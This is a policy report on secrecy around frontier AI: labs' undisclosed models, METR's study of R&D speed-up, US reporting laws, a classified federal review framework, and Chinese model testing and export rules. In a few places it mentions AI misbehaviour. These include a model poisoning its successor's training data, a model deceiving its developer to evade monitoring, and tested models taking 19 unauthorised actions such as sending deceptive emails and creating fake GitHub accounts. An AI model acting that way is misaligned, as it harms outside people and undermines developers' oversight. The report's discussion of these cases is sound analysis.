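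### How a hidden lead could grow

Companies use undisclosed models to build better models, so a company's lead could help it get further ahead. Suppose a company has a private model that lets it work twice as fast as a rival that has only public tools. In two months it does work that would take the rival four, which adds two months to its lead. If it also keeps the next model private, it starts the next round with a larger lead. Outsiders wouldn't see any of this until the company released something or published a result.

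The example is too simple in one respect, because the leading companies all have private models. A company's private model gives it an advantage over its rivals only to the extent that it is better than theirs. The company's lead over the public, which has no private model, could grow much faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether such a speed-up is happening. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.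 METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, but much research work has no clear right answer. The acceleration looks real, but a hidden lead could grow much faster if the true figure is closer to 3 than to 1.3.

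Anthropic's reporting shows how much an outsider can miss. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

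The line mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A fault could pass from one hidden model to the next, just as an improvement could. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's behaviour by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. A saboteur, or a model with aims of its own, could poison a successor's training data in a similar way. The longer a company works with models that nobody outside has examined, the more generations such a fault could pass through before anyone found it.

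### What the law makes companies report

Several laws now require AI companies to tell officials about internal models, but most of that information never reaches the public. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The main duties in these state laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's voluntary code of practice sets out how a company can meet binding duties under the AI Act. Maheshwari and colleagues treat the Californian, New York and European rules as the main ones that cover internal use.

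| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal models** | Summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months | Reports to the state on the risks of internal use | Risk assessment during development, with a full report before release |
| **Incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
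| **Outside checks** | No audit | No audit | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblowers** | Ban on retaliation against safety staff, and an anonymous channel inside the company | No section of its own | Promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities |

Illinois's law resembles the other two state laws but adds an audit. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year.

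The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report that a spy had copied an undisclosed model until somebody was hurt. The EU code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

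The public gets a company's general safety framework and, when the company releases a new model, a report about that model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so a company that keeps its best model in-house doesn't have to publish a report on it or tell the public it exists. California's emergency services office receives the summaries on internal use and the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. European officials also receive much fuller documents than the summaries companies publish.

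### The undisclosed-models loophole

The US federal government may not know how far ahead these models are either. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access. A model that its developer doesn't plan to release falls outside that schedule. The order also mentions determining whether "model(s) under development" qualify, but the America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether this gives officials any access. The institute calls the gap the "undisclosed-models loophole".

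The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic in June 2026 had a similar gap. A leaked version of the letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, so Anthropic's foreign employees could have lost access to Mythos 5 and kept using a better model. The institute worries about theft and about misuse by staff, especially foreign nationals, though it gives no example of an employee misusing an undisclosed model. It also points to Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, and the institute says the government cannot see its work.

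The institute offers three ways to close the loophole. In the simplest, the agencies that run the order's testing scheme would declare that the scheme covers undisclosed models. A company would then give officials access as soon as a model matched or beat its best existing one on the government's classified cyber tests. This needs no new order, but the scheme is voluntary, so a company could refuse.

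The President could instead require top companies to submit such models to agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Officials could then use a model to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else had access to the model. This option is the most useful for defence but also the most intrusive for companies.

A lighter alternative would be for companies to send regular reports, perhaps monthly, on what their undisclosed models can do. The reports might include test scores, how much computing power the models' internal use takes, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that hold them. Officials would know about the models without being able to use them.

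All three use a cyber test to decide which models count. A model that was exceptional at biology or AI research but only average at hacking might therefore not be counted. The institute suggests adding tests for other dangers once models are capable enough to need them.

If the reports ranked every company's hidden models and listed the weaknesses in the companies' defences, they would also be among the most valuable documents a foreign spy could steal. Each agency that received a copy would be another place to steal it from. Giving agencies the models' weights would be riskier still, though officials could test a model on the company's own machines without taking a copy.

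The institute makes the opposite point about theft. If a rival state steals a model that the US government has never seen, the attacker has better tools than the defenders, and the defenders don't know it. Both concerns are reasonable, and they apply to different information. Officials can learn that a dangerous model exists from its test scores, which are of little use for breaking into a data centre. The list of weaknesses is the part most worth leaving out, or keeping on the company's premises for officials to read.

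### Evaluators and employees as witnesses

Independent evaluators, as well as officials, can look inside AI companies. They used to test finished models shortly before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that was not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before it is finished, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and habits, which evaluators can't test by questioning the model.

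METR's pilot in early 2026 went further than such tests, but the participating companies could ask METR to remove specific claims. According to URIBurner's summary, any of them could also have withdrawn at any point without the public learning of it, so a reader of the report could not have known whether a fifth company had taken part and left.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information"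 and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the researchers' side. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

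OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company that lets evaluators in does need rules about what staff may tell them, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. But if the limits are unclear and the penalty is dismissal, careful people will say less than they are allowed to. According to the letter, this has already begun. SB 53 would be of limited help in such a case, because it protects reports to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company but doesn't list private evaluators.

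Anthropic has given independent evaluators a more formal role. Its chief executive committed the company to this step in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also argued that the industry should slow down. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

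*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in a few fixed categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

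METR studied the speed-up at Anthropic under looser terms, which let the company redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers got the conclusion and a list of the kinds of evidence behind it. Lorica notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models. The newer terms should allow more to be published, but Anthropic could still redact a lot if it interprets "model architecture" broadly.

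Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably not allow this. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. These weaknesses would be serious in a regulator but matter less in a witness, whose job is to find out what is happening and report it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, apart from free use of its models, and it published an unwelcome finding about the warning threshold.

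OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

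At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law that would make evaluators compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists four other elements of the law: risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. One of the speed limits would make a company wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that states could still set stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic would benefit from a law that held its competitors to something it already does, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. A legal duty would stop companies from sending evaluators away when their findings were awkward. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much a company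 may redact and who pays for enough evaluators to watch several companies at once.

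## What has the United States government made secret?

Since June 2026, US officials have classified their main tests of frontier models and shown the rules for reviewing those models only to a few companies. Before then, the government published some of what it learned from testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. A few days later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The older agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

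### The text of Executive Order 14409

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up secret tests and a voluntary review based on them. The tests, a "classified benchmarking process", measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials must also choose a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although the Commerce Department has a say through the head of CAISI's parent body.

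Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get access. The developer and the government choose those partners together, who can use their early access to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

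The order also provides that nothing "in this section" authorises officials to require a licence or approval before a company develops or releases a model. The clause doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

Another sentence leaves it unclear who controls the test results. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally refers to the decision that a model is covered. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, reads it as also letting the director decide when to share results (Budd (2026)), which would give an intelligence agency control over what outside researchers learn from the tests.

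### Who can learn what

A company finishing a model that it thinks is unusually good at hacking can't work out for itself whether the order covers the model, because the tests and the threshold are classified. hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the only way to find out is to approach the government. The company then learns the answer and perhaps some of the results. It knows its own trusted partners, but the order gives it no right to know who received a competitor's model or how far above the threshold that model scored. If the company never plans to release its model, the 30-day timetable doesn't apply, which is the loophole for undisclosed models.

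Outside researchers can't tell whether a model on sale went through the review, or how it performed, unless the company or an official reveals it. They can test the public version, but they can't compare their results with the government's or check whether the government's tests were any good.

The order gives no role to foreign governments, allied or rival, but it doesn't bar allies from becoming trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply. An ally can still make its own arrangements with an American developer, as Britain has, but only as long as the US government does not object.

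### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave the company ninety minutes to comply with a directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive banned foreigners from using Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), that the office had never before used its powers to control access to a model.

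Under American export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. The restriction could therefore apply to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. The company couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the government's justification. Officials cited technologies essential to national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. If the flaw was as serious as officials feared, they had good reason not to publish it. But customers then could not judge whether ninety minutes' notice was a proportionate response.

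Anthropic and the government settled the matter in private. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes how Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Officials first allowed an undisclosed group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. OpenAI, which had its own model waiting for release, couldn't see these discussions or learn from them what the government wanted.

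Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

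The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has seen a competitor lose its product for 18 days is unlikely to treat the next government request as optional. The think tank is liberal and critical of the president, but it accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. That is correct under the wording of the order, but OpenAI gave up a planned open launch at the government's request, so in practice the request worked much like a condition of release.

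### CAISI stops publishing, but not completely

In early June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal also reported that CAISI would probably keep testing and working with other agencies, but that it was now unclear whether it could tell the public the results. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

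In a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, Budd objected to silencing the civilian testers. He supports the NSA's involvement, worries about foreign theft of American technology, and does not object to classifying some of the tests. But he argues that published tests help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He wants CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

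In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did publish a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers can test such a model themselves, so keeping the results secret would have hidden little from them.

In August Representative Ro Khanna sent a letter citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). If those reports are right, CAISI had published results on hacking, the subject that the order classifies, while withholding results that wouldn't help hackers. Security can't explain that choice, but the agency's disarray might explain part of it. One head had lasted four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify both the departures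 and the blocked findings.

### Seven pages that the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time and went over it with industry on 4 August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it defines neither term clearly. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of them. That last rule would be unusual because it would restrict internal deployment.

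Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not apply to open-weight models after their release. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model, while larger competitors that attended the briefing were able to ask.

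Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported in September that more than two dozen organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish its AI framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The complaint comes from both left and right, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

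On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the review. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order created for finding and fixing software flaws with AI. The group sued on 1 September. It objects that the executive branch is choosing who may release and use powerful models without any oversight by Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its court filing, the group also raised the concern that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

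The government responded quickly to the lawsuit at first, handing over 132 pages by 15 September, but it had blacked out nearly everything. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it would release nothing more of what the group most wanted. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the attached index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

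| Records withheld | Dates in 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order that covers the legal basis, 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law on cyber information, and confidential business information |

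The index does show that officials were writing to companies about approved partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the choice of partners. The first message is dated the day the news about GPT-5.6 broke.

Protect Democracy had argued in September that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and that the framework appeared unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires the government to publish it. The national-security exemption protects only properly classified information, so the government is now treating at least part of the framework as classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the dispute by 6 November, and nothing since then suggests that the White House has released the framework.

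The public cannot read the government's rules for reviewing AI models, but the administration has been more open about a separate agreement. In late September six companies signed a public four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as self-regulation. Officials met the companies again on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

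### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The US government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request fits the order's timetable, which lets the US government see a covered model before any other partner.

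The drawback was that a second group of experts would start work later. In July, while testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails and fake accounts on the software site GitHub. The tests exposed dangerous behaviour but also caused some of it, because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Politico's sources didn't give this as the reason, though an American official could reasonably see it as grounds for tighter rules on testing.

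The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Because the framework is secret, Britain can't tell whether it permits this or officials made an exception. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the questions outsiders couldn't settle.

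### Which secrets the reasons justify

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A realistic cyber test may include a flaw that nobody has fixed or a method of attack that few people know. Publishing the task would show attackers where to look, and publishing the score would show them which model to use. Models might also be trained on a published test, which would make their scores on it unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which criticises the secrecy, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

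Temporary secrecy can be justified when it gives people time to repair networks. If a new model can break into a common kind of server, the owners of those servers need a few weeks' warning before the model is available to everyone. That justifies early access for defenders and perhaps a short delay for allied testers, though British networks need repairs too. But a rule about who reviews a model doesn't require any network repairs, so this reason can't explain why the framework is still secret four months after officials finished it.

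Whether to keep the review threshold secret is a harder question. If it were public, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. Keeping it secret means that a cautious developer has to approach the government every time, and a careless one can claim not to have known that its model crossed the threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but using a public screen, based on computing power or general capability, to tell developers whether they face a review. Some models would then be reviewed unnecessarily.

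A column in Semafor gives the best defence of keeping the framework private. It points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the government doesn't yet have a reliable way to certify a model as safe. The review's real purpose is to give American officials a head start on new means of attack and defence, which any government would want to keep secret. That is a good reason to hide what the reviewers find, but not who decides, how long they may take or whether a company can appeal, because knowing those details wouldn't help a hacker.

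The seven pages may also describe how the government guards the models it receives, and officials could fairly black out that part. The government says it can't separate any part of the framework for release. Outsiders can't check this claim, but a judge can by reading the document in private.

There are also fair reasons to withhold the names of the trusted partners. A list would show spies which organisations have early access to a powerful model, and the government says it drew the names from companies' confidential customer lists. These reasons do not apply to the criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if the criteria stay secret, the party denied access might never find out.

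The government has given no security reason for keeping the review's legal basis secret. It withheld the record describing it only to protect internal deliberations and legal advice. Those are ordinary grounds for keeping a draft private, but they don't prevent the White House from stating publicly which law it relies on.

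## What is China closing to foreigners?

Outsiders can test the best Chinese models more thoroughly than the best American ones, because Chinese companies usually publish the weights. Beijing has so far mainly restricted the researchers who build the models and foreign investment in their employers. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on AI technology, including the most capable models. Companies could still publish their weights under the draft, but they would have to report it to the Commerce Ministry.

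### Why Chinese models are easy to test

Evaluators who have downloaded a model's weights don't need the developer's help or permission to test it. CAISI (2026), the US testing unit, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud computers and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it had set the model up properly. DeepSeek could not see the test questions, block the testers or substitute a different model. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, to find out what it could do for a determined attacker.

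The weights show how large a model is, and the technical paper often gives the number of tokens the company trained it on. To estimate the compute used in pretraining, an analyst multiplies the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model that uses 50 billion weights for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Outsiders can't make this estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview because their sizes are secret.

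Chinese companies had commercial reasons to be this open. They won foreign users by offering cheap models that developers could download and adapt, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. A foreign business that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China, and the Chinese company doesn't have to serve that customer with its own chips, which American export controls have made scarce. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

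### What the evaluators found

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test of performance. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Weak safeguards are a serious flaw in a product, but they don't show how capable the model is.

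Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A government agency testing its country's rivals is under some pressure to rate them poorly, so its test scores deserve more weight than the language it uses to describe them. In 2025 the agency found that an American model did comparable work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests.

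CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, converted test scores into months. CAISI used nine tests, chosen before it saw the results, in five areas: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then applied item response theory, a method borrowed from school exams, which treats each AI model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

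On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was level with newer American models, which implied a lag of only two months. The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are used. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on a high-school mathematics contest (97% against 100%), but trailed by much more on a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%) and on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite programs in another language (44% against 78%). CAISI built PortBench and has kept it private, so developers can't train on the questions and outsiders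 can't check whether they are fair.

CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges. It capped how much text each model could process on the longer tasks, which may have lowered the scores of both V4 Pro and its competitors.

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was narrower. The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published it a week after the model's launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

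One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also gave K3 the simulated 32-step attack that the UK institute had used to test Mythos Preview. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. K3's overall hacking score is less certain than other models' because it comes from the browser test alone. The testers did not test K3 on science, mathematics or ordinary programming.

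### How many months behind?

The evidence supports several estimates of how many months China is behind. CAISI estimated eight months. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trail closed ones by an average of four months. K3 completed the simulated attack three months after the UK institute reported that Mythos Preview had done so, but by then the best American models could complete it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

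The gap also looks different when measured in points. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in mid-2023. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had shrunk during 2026. Most of these measures show a narrower gap than before, but their estimates of its size differ.

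All of these estimates leave out undisclosed models. The real gap is the public gap plus the Americans' hidden lead minus China's, all measured in months of American progress. Using CAISI's public gap of eight months and the America First Policy Institute's estimate of a two-month American hidden lead, the real gap was ten months if Chinese companies had nothing better in reserve, or six if they had models four months ahead of their own releases. Outsiders have no comparable figure for China's hidden lead, so they can't tell which answer is right.

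The measured gap also depends on release dates. It is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a strong new model, and it grows until the next release. If Chinese companies stopped releasing models, the gap would appear to grow by a month every month, even if they were keeping pace in private. The eight-month figure was a reasonable estimate of how far behind a user of Chinese models would have been in the spring of 2026, but it is a much less reliable guide to the AI capabilities available to the two governments.

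### From passports to export controls

China's first restrictions were on travel by AI staff. DeepSeek staff began handing over their passports after the company's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading researchers at other private companies were also being asked to give their passports to their employers, because their work might involve state or commercial secrets. The Next Web calls this in effect an informal ban on leaving the country, with no review by a judge. It is often unclear whether the rule comes from the company or the government.

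Chinese authorities reportedly feared that travelling researchers would leak technical information, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips. Whatever the reason, foreigners lose the chance to talk to these researchers at conferences or hire them. In late April officials told companies including Moonshot and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to refuse American investment unless they had prior clearance. Investors usually see a company's accounts and plans, so this instruction closed another source of information.

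By July the government was considering limits on the models themselves. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed such limits with large technology companies. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks as a national security offence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies.

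The proposal of 16 October was milder than those talks had suggested. The commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue bans exports of some technologies and restricts exports of a longer list, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws.

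The draft also covers powerful general models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports the thresholds given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or ability among the top ten in the world. Training Grok 4 took about five times the compute threshold. The top-ten threshold could cover a strong Chinese model even if its developer used little compute to train it.

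In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by state television, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply. The main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a model through a Chinese website gets answers but not the weights, so the technology stays in China.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the October draft |
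|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through a website, an app or a link to other software (an API) | No export control |
| Publishes a restricted model's weights openly | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud computers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Exports a model trained on the state's most sensitive data, or an agent built for defence | Ban |

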